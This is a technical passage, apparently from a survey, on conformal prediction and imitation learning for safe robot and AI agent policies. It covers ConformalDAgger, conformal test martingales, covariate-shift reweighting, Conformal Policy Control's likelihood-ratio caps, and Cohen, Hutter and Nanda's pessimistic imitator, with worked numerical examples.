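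When the expert acts only sometimes, γ/p replaces γ in the numerator, with p at its lowest value. Zhao and colleagues state this bound for the actual error rate, but their proof averages over which of the expert's answers arrive. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) states its version for the expected error rate, which is the safer reading. With p = 0.2 and the same B and γ, the expected error is within 2.5 percentage points of the target after 1,000 steps. A single run would typically deviate by about another 2 points, depending on which steps the expert saw.

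The bound no longer applies if p can be zero. If the robot asks for help only when its uncertainty is above a fixed cutoff, and nobody ever steps in unprompted, a robot that is confidently wrong never gets the answer that would correct it. The guarantee therefore depends on some checks happening regardless of how confident the robot is.

*Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) proves a similar bound for delayed answers, provided that they arrive in order and only a limited number arrive at once. Its system also requests answers more often when its uncertainty is larger. In one experiment, this cut requests by about 40% compared with asking every time, while the intervals stayed about the same size.

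### Ten errors in one dangerous stretch

A robot can meet its long-run target exactly and still fail at every step that matters. Suppose it clears a table in 100 steps, with α = 10%, γ = 0.1 cm and a starting margin of 1 cm, and an expert supplies the correct action at each step. For the first 90 steps the robot carries plates, and the expert's action stays within 0.05 cm of the robot's plan. For the last ten it carries a knife, and the expert's action is 5 cm from the plan.

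| Steps | Expert's distance from the plan | Margin at the start | Margin at the end | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–90, plates | 0.05 cm | 1.0 cm | 0.1 cm | 0 of 90 |
| 91–100, knife | 5 cm | 0.1 cm | 1.0 cm | 10 of 10 |

The error rate is exactly 10%, and the margin has returned to its starting value. If the robot repeats the task forever without retraining, the interval is wrong every time it handles the knife, even though the average error rate stays at the 10% target.

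A larger step size adapts faster but makes the margin fluctuate more. With γ = 10 cm, the first error with the knife would widen the margin by 9 cm, enough to cover the next few actions. The margin would then shrink by 1 cm per step until another error occurred, perhaps with a plate. Gibbs and Candès describe the same trade-off between adapting quickly and staying stable.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method by predicting Amazon's share price with several forecasting models, giving the method the true price only 10% of the time. With a neural network called a transformer and a moderate step size, the intervals contained 90.2% of prices, almost exactly the target. But the longest run of consecutive prices outside the intervals averaged 29.

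The average error rate can be right even when the intervals are useless. Intervals that contain every possible action in nine of every ten steps and no actions in the tenth have an error rate of exactly 10% on any data. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) warn about such solutions in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* and instead measure how far the chance of an error at each step, given the past, is from α.

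Forcing the average to stay very close to the target can also make the interval worse at each step. With a perfect margin and independent data, the number of errors in 10,000 steps would still vary by about 30 either side of 1,000. The constant step size in the earlier example keeps the total within 21 of its target, so the margin must sometimes be too wide or too narrow to offset earlier chance variation. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) show in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that this can be avoided if the average may deviate by an amount that shrinks no faster than 1/√T. Their method uses the ordinary conformal threshold and overrides it only when the average is about to leave the permitted range.

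### When the expert changes strategy

In Zhao and colleagues' simulation, a robot arm learned from ten demonstrations to carry a cup to a particular spot. It then made two attempts in each of 15 rounds and was retrained after every round. In one scenario, the simulated expert switched to a different spot at round 5. The expert also intervened unprompted at 20% of steps, so the robot would see its first sign of the switch after about five steps on average.

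Before the switch, the expert was in control for about 20% of steps. At the switch, this rose to about 60% with ConformalDAgger but only about 30% with EnsembleDAgger. The rate at which ConformalDAgger's intervals missed the expert's action peaked at 40% and fell to 20% in later rounds. For EnsembleDAgger, which used intervals of three standard deviations across its policies, the miss rate peaked at 100% and fell to 40%. ConformalDAgger's later rate of 20% was still twice the 10% target that Zhao and colleagues used in their price and hardware experiments.

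The retrained ConformalDAgger policy also followed the new strategy more closely than EnsembleDAgger's. LazyDAgger asked for more help than ConformalDAgger. The methods performed similarly when the expert didn't change or when only the robot's starting position changed.

These results depend partly on the cutoff for asking, which Zhao and colleagues tuned so that the robot asked little in the early rounds. With the cutoff at 0.03 instead of 0.06, the robot asked 70% to 80% of the time even before anything had changed. At 0.18 or above, the robot might not detect its uncertainty and would have to rely on the expert to intervene unprompted.

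In a hardware test, a seven-jointed arm learned from 50 demonstrations to wipe a marker line off a whiteboard with straight strokes. The expert then switched to a zigzag. Over 25 attempts, ConformalDAgger's requests led to about 35 time steps of expert help, considerably more than when the expert kept wiping straight. Requests from SafeDAgger and EnsembleDAgger rose only slightly. LazyDAgger's requests followed a similar pattern to ConformalDAgger's in some attempts. After retraining, ConformalDAgger produced the clearest zigzag, as judged by eye.

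An error in these experiments means only that the expert and the robot disagree. The robot with the sponge was still within the range of its demonstrations, wiping exactly as people had shown it, but the expert had adopted a new habit and ConformalDAgger treated that habit as the one to follow.

### Asking only about unfamiliar situations

*Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) uses a novelty score to decide when to ask the expert. Its method, CRSAIL, scores the robot's current situation by its distance to the fifth-nearest one in the expert data. CRSAIL runs the initial policy to collect situations, sets a conformal threshold on their distances, and then asks the expert about any later situation beyond that threshold.

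Firouzkouhi and colleagues set α between 0.93 and 0.95, so at first the robot would ask about more than 90% of situations. As the expert data grow, more situations lie close to a known one and the robot asks less. Recalibrating after each round would undo this, because about the same share of current situations would always exceed the new threshold. The fixed threshold therefore works well for deciding when to use an expert's time, but it has no valid error rate. They acknowledge that successive situations are correlated and the policy keeps changing, so they treat the conformal guarantee as an idealised reference.

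They tested CRSAIL on simulated tasks with trained programs as the experts. In one task, a robot arm had to push an object to a target. Starting from 5,000 expert examples, CRSAIL made 463 requests in 2,000 steps, compared with 911 for EnsembleDAgger and 2,000 for DAgger. All three reached the expert's level in every run. On a hopping task, CRSAIL averaged 37% as many requests as DAgger, but another method, ThriftyDAgger, needed 28%.

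ConformalDAgger can detect the switch from straight strokes to a zigzag only by comparing the robot's plans with the expert's actions. CRSAIL would miss the switch, because the whiteboard and the arm's positions would resemble those in the demonstrations.

### Betting that the demonstrators have changed

A conformal test martingale is a running total of evidence that a stream of examples is no longer exchangeable. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes it as gambling against the hypothesis that conformal p-values are uniformly distributed.

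The engineer compares each new demonstration with all the earlier ones, computes a randomised p-value, and then adds the demonstration to the pool. If the stream is exchangeable, these p-values are uniform and independent, because the rank of the newest demonstration does not depend on how the earlier ones ranked among themselves. Testing many actions against one fixed archive instead gives correlated p-values.

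An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1. Before each p-value arrives, they choose a non-negative function f whose average over the interval from 0 to 1 is 1. The capital is then multiplied by f(p):

capital after n demonstrations = f₁(p₁) × f₂(p₂) × … × f_n(p_n)

For example, f could equal 3 when p is at most 0.1 and 7/9 otherwise. This is a fair bet, since 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1. If the p-values are 0.04, 0.50, 0.08, 0.02 and 0.30, the capital grows to about 16.

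The engineer raises an alarm when the capital reaches some level C. If the stream is exchangeable, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1/C. This is Ville's inequality, which *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) uses to interpret the capital. A gambler who stops on reaching C is still playing a fair game, so their expected capital can't exceed 1, as it would if they reached C with probability above 1/C. With C = 100, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1% over any number of demonstrations. The martingale needs far fewer demonstrations than the union bound because it tests whether the stream has changed instead of judging each action separately.

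The gambler may base the next bet on past p-values but not on the demonstrations. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains that a martingale based on the full data would almost surely stay constant, so it could never detect anything.

How quickly the alarm comes depends on the size of the change. Suppose that after the change a share s of p-values are at most 0.1, instead of 10%. The best bet of this form multiplies the capital by s/0.1 for those p-values and by (1 − s)/0.9 for the rest. Its logarithm then grows on average by

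D = s·ln(s/0.1) + (1 − s)·ln((1 − s)/0.9)

per demonstration, so reaching C takes about ln(C)/D demonstrations.

| Share of p-values at most 0.1 after the change | Demonstrations until the capital reaches 100 |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 9 |
| 30% | about 30 |
| 20% | about 104 |
| 15% | about 376 |

Halving the size of the change makes detection take three to four times as long.

The table's figures are optimistic because they assume that the gambler knows s and that the pool of old demonstrations is large. A gambler who doesn't know s could divide the capital equally among ten bets, but the best bet would then have to reach 1,000 to guarantee a total of 100, which takes 50% longer. New demonstrations also join the pool, and if it is small, they soon make the changed behaviour look ordinary.

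The capital also tends to shrink while nothing is wrong. With the bet designed for s = 30%, it falls to about 1/100,000 after 100 ordinary demonstrations, so a later change would take about 106 demonstrations to detect instead of 30. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews conformal versions of two standard procedures, CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, that avoid this problem. CUSUM raises an alarm when the capital has grown enough from its lowest point so far. These procedures limit how often false alarms occur, but some will occur over a long enough period.

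The demonstrations in the stream must also be comparable. If the robot asks for help only when it is uncertain, its requests produce unusual demonstrations from the start, and the capital grows even if the expert hasn't changed. An engineer could use only the expert's unprompted checks, if they occur at random. Steps within one run depend on each other, so it would be safer to take one check from each run. Retraining changes which situations the robot reaches, so the test should restart with each new policy. Detecting the 30% change would then take about 30 runs of the same policy.

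### When to drop old demonstrations

Once demonstrators have changed, old demonstrations give the wrong threshold, but dropping them leaves fewer for calibration. Suppose the old threshold was set for a 5% false alarm rate, but 12% of the demonstrators' new actions score above it. Keeping it makes the false alarm rate 7 percentage points too high. A threshold calibrated on just 19 new, independent demonstrations gives a rate that averages 5%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. That is less than the 7-point error, so switching is already better. If only 6% of new actions exceed the old threshold, the engineer should wait for about 475 new demonstrations, because a smaller set would add more error than it removed.

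Liang and colleagues automate this choice with DriftOCP, which checks for signs of drift and updates the calibration set accordingly. They prove that, for independent data and a separately trained score, DriftOCP's total deviation from the target error rate is as small as possible up to a logarithmic factor, under both sudden changes and gradual drift.

ConformalDAgger drops training data by age instead. In simulation, it keeps the latest 300 situation-action pairs. A round has at most 200 steps, so if the expert acts in 20% of them, the buffer covers at least seven rounds. Dropping old pairs helps the robot forget an abandoned strategy, but it can erase a rare emergency manoeuvre that hasn't been needed lately.

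An old demonstration is still evidence about the support, because a person did once act that way. The engineer can keep it for that purpose but leave it out of the calibration set, which should describe how the demonstrators behave now. Before dropping anything, the engineer should also find out what triggered the alarm, since a moved camera can trigger the same alarm as a new human habit.

If the score measures distance from the robot's planned action, the engineer must also recompute the old scores after retraining, because the new policy plans different actions. Demonstrations used in retraining can no longer serve for calibration, so the calibration set needs separate human checks, made at random.

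## Conformal Policy Control: limiting how far a new policy moves from a safe one

Retraining makes old calibration data unrepresentative, because the new policy acts differently. But if engineers can compute how likely each policy is to take each recorded action, they can reweight the old data instead of discarding them. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use such weights to decide how far a new policy may depart from one known to be safe. They cap how much more likely the new policy can be than the safe one to take any given action, and set the cap so that average harm stays close to a chosen limit.

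### Reweighting for different situations

The weights come from Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. Under covariate shift, situations occur with different frequencies in use than in calibration, but what people do in each situation stays the same. Suppose 10 of 100 calibration drives took place at night, but the system will do half its driving at night. Each night drive then gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each daytime drive a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. These weights are likelihood ratios, the probability of a situation in use divided by its probability in calibration. The p-value becomes

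p = (weight of the new example + weight of calibration examples scoring at least as high) / (weight of the new example + weight of all calibration examples)

With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. The false alarm guarantee still holds if the weights are correct or are all wrong by the same factor.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, using intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Ordinary intervals did so 90.2% of the time on similar data, but only 82.2% after the researchers changed the mix of wing sections. Weighting with the true ratio raised this to 90.8%, although the result varied more across splits of the data.

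It varied more because much of the evidence comes from a few heavily weighted examples. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size as the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. By this rule, the 100 drives in the driving example have an effective sample size of about 36. The lowest possible p-value for a new night drive is 5/105, or 4.8%, so a test at the 5% level can only just flag one.

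Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, gives bounds on coverage for the particular calibration set used. In one example, a group makes up 0.05% of the calibration data and about 1% of the data in use, so its weight is 21. A bound based on the largest weight would effectively make the calibration set 21 times smaller. Pournaderi shows that at a 5% error level, the main term depends instead on the average weight over the 5% of cases in use with the highest weights, which is 5.2 in this example. However, no weighting can help with a situation that never occurs under the calibration distribution.

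### Reweighting for different actions

Suppose an engineer replaces a safe policy with a new one, and the situations stay the same but the actions change. The weight of each recorded action is then its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the safe one. The engineer can compute both probabilities. The average of weight × loss over the safe policy's recorded actions estimates the new policy's risk, or expected loss.

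Suppose an AI agent handles refund requests, and the loss is 1 if its decision turns out to be a mistake and 0 otherwise.

| Action | Safe policy | New policy | Weight | Chance of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer to a colleague | 70% | 10% | 0.14 | 1% |
| Partial refund | 25% | 40% | 1.6 | 4% |
| Full refund | 5% | 50% | 10 | 20% |

The safe policy's risk is 2.7% and the new policy's is 11.7%. An engineer can estimate the second figure from the safe policy's records before the new policy handles any requests.

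### Why choosing a policy from the same data is a problem

The estimate is unbiased for a policy fixed in advance. But an engineer who estimates the risk of many candidates and picks the boldest one that looks safe will tend to pick one whose estimate is too low. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true risk of 10%, and the engineer estimates each from a separate set of 100 actions. Each estimate has about a 6% chance of being 5% or lower, but there is about a 69% chance that at least one of the 20 is that low. Estimates from the same records are not independent, so the 69% would differ, but the chosen policy's estimate would still tend to be too low.

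Choosing the policy also affects what data the engineer collects next. Suppose full refunds caused no mistakes in 20 recorded cases, which has a 12% chance of happening even if the true mistake rate is 10%. A policy trained on those cases will give more full refunds, and reweighting the same cases will again estimate the risk of full refunds at zero. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) calls this dependence between a learned model and the data it is used on feedback covariate shift, and provides valid prediction sets for data that the model helped to choose. Prinster and colleagues point out that such guarantees cover a policy that is already fixed, and no longer hold if the engineer uses the prediction sets to select the policy.

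### Conformal risk control

A method called conformal risk control does allow the data to select a setting, under one restriction. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) considers a setting λ, such as an alarm threshold, and a loss between 0 and B for each example. The restriction is that raising λ never increases any example's loss. The engineer chooses the smallest λ for which

(sum of the n calibration losses + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

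and the expected loss on a new exchangeable example is then at most α. The extra B allows for the worst possible loss on the new example. If the loss is 1 when a human demonstration's novelty score exceeds λ and 0 otherwise, this rule gives the ordinary conformal threshold.

The proof compares this λ with the one the engineer would choose if they knew the new example's loss. That ideal λ keeps the average of all n + 1 losses at most α, so by exchangeability the new example's expected loss is at most α too. The actual λ is at least as high, because the engineer chose it assuming the new example has the largest possible loss, and a higher λ can't increase the loss.

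This last step fails for losses that can go up as well as down. Suppose a medical answer contains one false claim with confidence 0.9 and two true claims with confidence 0.8 and 0.7. The system keeps only claims above a threshold, and the loss is the share of kept claims that are false. As the threshold rises past each claim, the loss goes from 33% to 50% to 100%, and then to zero when no claims are left. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that for such losses the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B.

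One remedy replaces each loss with the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but can be very cautious. For example, the medical answer would count as 100% false at every threshold below 0.9. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this remedy with applying the same correction to the average loss, which is less cautious but was guaranteed only for large samples.

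Prinster and colleagues instead start at the safest setting and move towards riskier ones, stopping before the first one that fails the test. Their guarantee then has an extra term that depends on how much the chosen setting changes when one calibration example is replaced. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) also bases its guarantee on this kind of stability, and shows that the original method is perfectly stable when raising λ never increases the loss.

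### Capping the ratio

In policy control, the adjustable setting is a cap β on the likelihood ratio. It doesn't change how harmful a full refund is, only how often the agent gives one. The capped policy's probabilities are proportional to

min(new policy's probability, β × safe policy's probability)

These values sum to ψ, which is at most 1, and dividing each by ψ gives probabilities. The result is the safe policy when β is very small and the new policy when β is large. The table shows the refund agent under four caps.

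| Cap β | Refer to a colleague | Partial refund | Full refund | Risk | Largest increase over the safe policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (safe policy) | 70% | 25% | 5% | 2.7% | none |
| 0.8 | 29% | 59% | 12% | 5.0% | 2.4 times |
| 4 | 14% | 57% | 29% | 8.1% | 5.7 times |
| 10 (new policy) | 10% | 40% | 50% | 11.7% | 10 times |

The agent can use rejection sampling to follow the capped policy without computing ψ. It draws an action from the new policy without carrying it out, and accepts it with probability β × (safe probability)/(new probability), or always if that value exceeds 1. If it rejects the action, it draws again. With β = 0.8, it accepts every referral, half the partial refunds and 8% of the full refunds. It accepts 34% of proposals overall, so it needs about three draws per request.

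To choose β, the engineer tries caps in increasing order. For each cap, they compute a weighted average of the recorded losses, with weights that match the capped policy, and include an imaginary new action with the worst possible loss B and the largest possible weight. They keep the last cap before this average first exceeds α. In the refund example, a target of α = 5% would allow β = 0.8 if the true risks were known. With 1,000 recorded requests, the imaginary action lowers the cap to about 0.67.

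The imaginary action also limits how far the new policy can move from the safe one, even when the records contain no mistakes. With 1,000 recorded actions, a 5% target and a maximum loss of 1, a policy fails the test if it makes any action more than about 53 times as likely as the safe policy does, because the imaginary action alone then contributes more than 5%.

After the first round, the records come from several policies, each shaped by earlier results. The exact weights extend the permutation argument for conformal p-values, which counts all orderings of the data equally. The engineer instead weights each ordering by the probability that the successive policies would have produced it. A record's weight is the share of the total probability that belongs to orderings in which it comes last. Even 20 records have about 2.4 × 10^18 orderings, so Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights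 by treating all the records as independent draws from a mixture of the past policies. They estimate the largest possible weight from a sample of proposed actions.

### The theorem and its assumptions

With exact weights, Prinster and colleagues prove that the capped policy's expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where ε measures instability. It is the average relative change in the chosen cap when a different calibration example is left out. With α = 5% and B = 1, the bound is about 6% for ε = 1% and 14.5% for ε = 10%.

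In the refund example with 1,000 records, leaving out one mistaken full refund raises the cap by roughly a fifth. Most records contain no mistake, and removing one of them barely changes the cap, so ε is around 2%, which gives a bound of about 7%. Prinster and colleagues describe how to lower the target to make up for instability in their version of conformal risk control, and say a similar correction would work for policies.

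The theorem also requires the following:

- The safe policy's true risk is at most α, and it passes the calibration test.
- Every loss lies between 0 and B.
- The engineer can compute the probability of each action under every policy.
- All the policies can take the same actions. If the new policy never referred requests to a colleague, no cap could recover the safe policy. Mixing in a little of the safe policy fixes this.
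- The environment doesn't change, so requests keep arriving in the same mix and each action remains as risky as before.

A language model computes a probability for each token it generates, so it is realistic to assume its probabilities are known. Probabilities are harder to obtain for the flow-matching robot policies that FAIL-Detect monitors. An engineer could estimate the probability ratios instead, but estimation errors would invalidate the exact guarantee.

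Prinster and colleagues prove from the formula for the cap that doubling β changes the probability of any action by at most a factor of two. The policy therefore changes smoothly with β, and the proof requires no assumption about the environment.

The guarantee is marginal, so the agent could make far more mistakes on one kind of request than on others. Prinster and colleagues compare it with Seldonian algorithms, whose guarantees hold with a chosen confidence. Those algorithms return a policy only if they have enough evidence that it meets the limit, but they can't make another developer's unsafe policy usable by restricting it.

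### Medical answers, data selection and sequence design

The medical experiment tested the new version of conformal risk control without capping a policy. Prinster and colleagues used about 4,850 medical questions that GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered. GPT-4o had split each answer into separate claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had checked the claims against reference answers. The method kept only claims above a confidence threshold, to limit the average share of false claims among those it kept.

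Over 25 random splits of the data, that share stayed at or below its target for all 20 targets, which ranged from 0.5% to 10%. The method also kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives, and often many more. One alternative used the cautious correction for losses that can rise. The other, Learn Then Test, gives a guarantee with high confidence instead of on average. "False" here means only that GPT-3.5-Turbo found no support for the claim in the reference.

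In another experiment, Prinster and colleagues capped a policy that chose which data to learn from. The datasets covered a robot arm (8,192 records), wing noise (1,503) and medical spending (33,005). The learner started with 48 records of typical cases and chose ten more, favouring those it was least certain about. The researchers labelled records with unusual combinations of features as likely to be infeasible, and set a limit of 20% on infeasible choices. The capped policy stayed within the limit while its prediction error fell, and on some datasets it ended with a lower error than the uncapped policy. The design favoured this outcome because infeasible records had noisier measurements.

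Only about ten of the first 48 records were used for calibration. With ten records and a 20% target, the imaginary worst-case action alone rules out any policy that makes a record more than about 2.5 times as likely as it was under the starting policy, so the first choices had to stay close to that policy.

The third experiment imitated the design of biological molecules, using an artificial scoring function. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols from an alphabet of 32. A sequence scored well if it contained four hidden patterns, and was infeasible if it contained a forbidden pair of neighbouring symbols. The safe policy had learned from about 100,000 sequences produced by a genetic algorithm. Prinster and colleagues then trained it over 20 more rounds to prefer higher-scoring sequences.

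Without a cap, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%. The cap held this share near the chosen limit while scores continued to improve. Limits above 60% sometimes gave slightly better sequences than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Such a loose limit makes sense when a failed proposal only wastes a test. An agent whose mistakes injure people would need a far lower limit and a safe policy that already met it.

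In another test, on a two-dimensional optimisation problem, the capped method kept violations well below a limit of 40%, while the same method without the cap exceeded the limit at all three settings. All the experiments with capped policies used approximate weights, so they support the practical method but are not an exact test of the theorem.

### What the cap implies for the support

An action with probability zero under the safe policy also has probability zero under the capped policy, for any β. This follows from the formula for the cap and needs no calibration data. The engineer has access to the safe policy's probabilities, unlike the demonstrators', and so doesn't have to infer the safe policy's support from samples.

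The cap also ensures that, in a single decision, any event is at most β/ψ times as likely as under the safe policy. This bound is close to β when the cap removes little of the new policy's probability, so that ψ is near 1, but it can otherwise be much larger. In the refund example, β = 0.8 allows an event to become up to 2.4 times as likely.

This limit applies even to harms that nobody thought to measure, and a novelty test has no comparable guarantee. Suppose one full refund in a thousand under the safe policy goes to a fraudster, and the engineer recorded only complaints from honest customers. With β = 0.8, full refunds to fraudsters can become at most 2.4 times as common.

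If the safe policy is a language model, the statement about impossible actions usually rules nothing out, because such a model normally gives every token, and therefore every output, a positive probability. If β/ψ is 3, a dangerous reply with probability one in a billion under the safe policy can rise to three in a billion under the new one.

Some systems sample only from the most likely tokens and give the rest probability zero. If the engineer uses this truncated model as the safe policy, the excluded tokens stay impossible. But the cutoff is a software setting, and it may exclude words that people would use and keep others they never would.

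### From a factor of 2 to a factor of a million

A limit on each decision still allows much larger changes over a whole task. If each action can become at most twice as likely, a sequence of 20 actions can become up to 2^20 (about a million) times as likely.

Suppose a robot's safe policy turns left or right with equal probability at each of 20 junctions, and the robot reaches a staircase only if it turns left at all 20. Under the safe policy, this happens about once in a million runs. A new policy that always turns left doubles the probability of a left turn at each junction, so a cap of β = 2 leaves it unchanged, and the robot reaches the staircase on every run.

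To keep the factor for the whole task at 2, the engineer would have to limit each of the 20 steps to a factor of 2^(1/20), about 1.035. The agent could then barely depart from the safe policy at any step.

Alternatively, the engineer could treat the whole task as one action and cap its probability. The sequence-design experiment in effect did this, since each proposal was a complete sequence of 32 symbols that the model could discard without consequence. But an agent that sends messages or moves objects can't discard a run after carrying it out. It would have to plan the whole run beforehand or try it in an accurate simulator.

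Factors can also multiply across rounds of training. Prinster and colleagues allow the reference policy to be either the original safe policy or the capped policy from the previous round. If the reference moves each time and each round allows a factor of 2, the total after 20 rounds can again reach about a million. The calibrated limit on the measured loss still applies in each round, but nearly all the protection against unmeasured events is lost. Keeping the original policy as the reference prevents the factors from multiplying across rounds.

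### The safe policy and the people it learned from

Every guarantee so far compares the capped policy with the safe policy. A safe policy trained to imitate people may still do things they never would. If it could take an unsafe action, the capped policy could take it too.

A bound relative to the demonstrators also requires a bound on the imitation error. Suppose that in a given situation, the imitation model's probability for any event is within 1 percentage point of the human demonstrators' probability. An action that no demonstrator takes could then have a probability of 1% under the model, and 2.4% under a capped policy with β/ψ = 2.4. To rule the action out, the engineer would need to know that the model gives it zero probability, and the engineer can't tell from the demonstrations which actions need zero probability.

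Using the demonstrators themselves as the safe policy would remove the imitation error, but nobody knows how likely a person was to take each action. The engineer would have to estimate those probabilities with a model, and errors in the estimates would distort both the cap and the weights. For the same reason, recordings of people can't simply replace the safe policy's own records in calibration.

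The engineer can still account for human behaviour in the loss by assigning 1 to each recorded action that reviewers mark "I would not", as in the proposal for conformal selection. With α = 5%, the average share of such actions would then stay near 5% under the theorem, apart from the stability term. The imitation model would first have to meet the same 5% limit.

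## The pessimistic imitator: a learner that asks when its models of the demonstrator disagree

A single imitation model may misjudge how likely people are to take each action. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) uses many models of the demonstrator at once. The imitator's probability of taking an action is the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose. The method doesn't need exchangeability, but it assumes that one of the models is exactly right.

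### The lowest probability among plausible models

The imitator starts with a finite or countable list of candidate policies, each with a positive prior weight, and the weights add up to 1. Whenever the demonstrator chooses an action, the imitator applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each policy's weight by the probability that policy gave the action and then rescaling the weights to add up to 1. The imitator's own actions leave the weights unchanged because they carry no information about the demonstrator.

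The imitator ranks its models by weight. It counts a model as plausible if the model's weight is at least κ times the combined weight of that model and every model ranked above it. The engineer chooses the cutoff κ, and a smaller κ lets more models count as plausible.

Suppose an agent handles refund requests for a clerk, and two models of the clerk have a weight of 50% each.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Lowest | Average |
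|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer to a colleague | 70% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Partial refund | 25% | 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Full refund | 5% | 0% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

The pessimistic imitator acts alone 75% of the time and asks the clerk 25% of the time. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would always act alone, following the average of the models' predictions. If model B is correct, the clerk never gives full refunds and neither does the pessimistic imitator, but the ordinary imitator gives them in 2.5% of cases.

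If B is correct, the clerk's answers gradually reduce A's weight. With κ = 1%, A drops out after about 26 answers, spread over about 103 requests. The imitator then follows B and stops asking. If A is correct, B drops out the first time the clerk answers with a full refund.

### What the theorems guarantee

The learner could also, by bad luck, drop the true policy from the set it considers plausible. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true policy stays in that set forever with probability at least 1 − κ/w, where w is the policy's prior weight. In the refund example, this lower bound is 98%.

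The betting argument used earlier to detect a change in the demonstrators also bounds the chance that the true policy drops out. Let a gambler's capital be the true policy's initial weight, w, divided by its current weight. The capital starts at 1, and its expected value never rises if the demonstrator follows that policy. The policy can't drop out before the capital reaches w/κ, which by Ville's inequality happens with probability at most κ/w.

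As long as the true policy is among the plausible ones, the imitator never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take, because it uses the lowest probability that any plausible policy gives that action, which is zero. This certifies that the agent stays within the demonstrator's support, which no distribution-free test can do. The earlier impossibility proof doesn't apply because this guarantee depends on the true policy's prior weight, so it can't be equally strong for every possible demonstrator.

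The imitator also asks less and less often. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, then

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ (number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / κ³

The right-hand side doesn't grow with the number of steps, so θ must tend to zero. The imitator may still never stop asking. For example, θ could fall as 1/√t, where t is the number of steps so far. The imitator would then ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and keep asking occasionally after that.

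The probability of an unlikely event is harder to bound. While the true policy is plausible, the imitator's own choices give an action at most the demonstrator's probability. The imitator also asks for help with probability θ, and the demonstrator then acts, which adds θ times the demonstrator's probability. Each step therefore multiplies the probability of any sequence of events by at most 1 + θ, relative to the demonstrator. If the refund agent asked with probability 25% at each of 103 steps and never asked again, these factors would multiply to at most 1.25¹⁰³, or about 10 billion. An event with a one-in-a-trillion chance under the clerk would then have at most a 1% chance under the imitator.

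In general, how often the imitator asks is random, and a bad event may coincide with an unusually long period of uncertainty. Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows for this and shows that an event's probability under the imitator, while the true policy is plausible, tends to zero as its probability under the demonstrator does. But the bound shrinks extremely slowly. For the two-model refund agent and 1,000 requests, it drops below 100% only if the event's probability under the clerk is below roughly 10^(−24,500). In practice, the theorem is much more useful for events that are impossible under the demonstrator than for rare ones.

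None of these results requires the environment to restart, and both the environment and the demonstrator may respond to everything that has happened so far. Earlier theory, including the analysis of DAgger, assumed repeated attempts at a task, which Cohen and colleagues compare to giving a driving agent a new car after every crash. The bound on unlikely events does require that the environment and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. That condition would fail if customers became angrier on learning that software had refused their refund.

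### A travel agency with three fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on an imaginary travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The agent includes each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. This gives 12 unknown probabilities and 3¹² (531,441) possible models. A client quits if the recommendations become 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the one the client wants.

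Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked 486.75 ± 52.63 times per run, and no client quit. Clients needed a recommendation in three-eighths of the steps, about 12,288 per run, so the imitator asked in about 4% of those steps. Twenty runs without a loss are still compatible with up to a 14% chance of losing a client in any one run.

The cutoff of κ = 10^(−14) made the imitator very cautious. After 1,000 steps of one run, the travel agent would have chosen a particular combination of features for one client 22% of the time, but the imitator would have chosen it by itself only 11% of the time. A rival model with only about a four-millionth of the true model's weight still counted as plausible.

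The theorem's bound greatly overstates how much the imitator needs to ask. If all the models start with equal weight, the bound on the sum of θ³ is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768. The small number of requests is therefore an experimental result, and the experiment favoured the imitator because its list of models included the true policy by construction.

### The assumption that the demonstrator is on the list

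When the demonstrator is a real person, an engineer could try to satisfy this assumption by including in the list every program that outputs a policy, with prior weights that halve for each extra bit of program length. This longer list makes the assumption easier to believe, because it contains any demonstrator whose behaviour a program can reproduce exactly, but it makes the guarantee less useful. If the shortest program that reproduces the demonstrator has 1,000 bits, its prior weight w is about 2^(−1,000), and κ must be smaller still. The bound on requests grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴, so it would exceed 2^4,000.

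Recording many demonstrations before the imitator starts would help if they quickly ruled out most of the other models, but not much if many models behaved identically at first and differed only later. The engineer must also choose κ without knowing w, and Cohen and colleagues say they can't offer general guidance on this.

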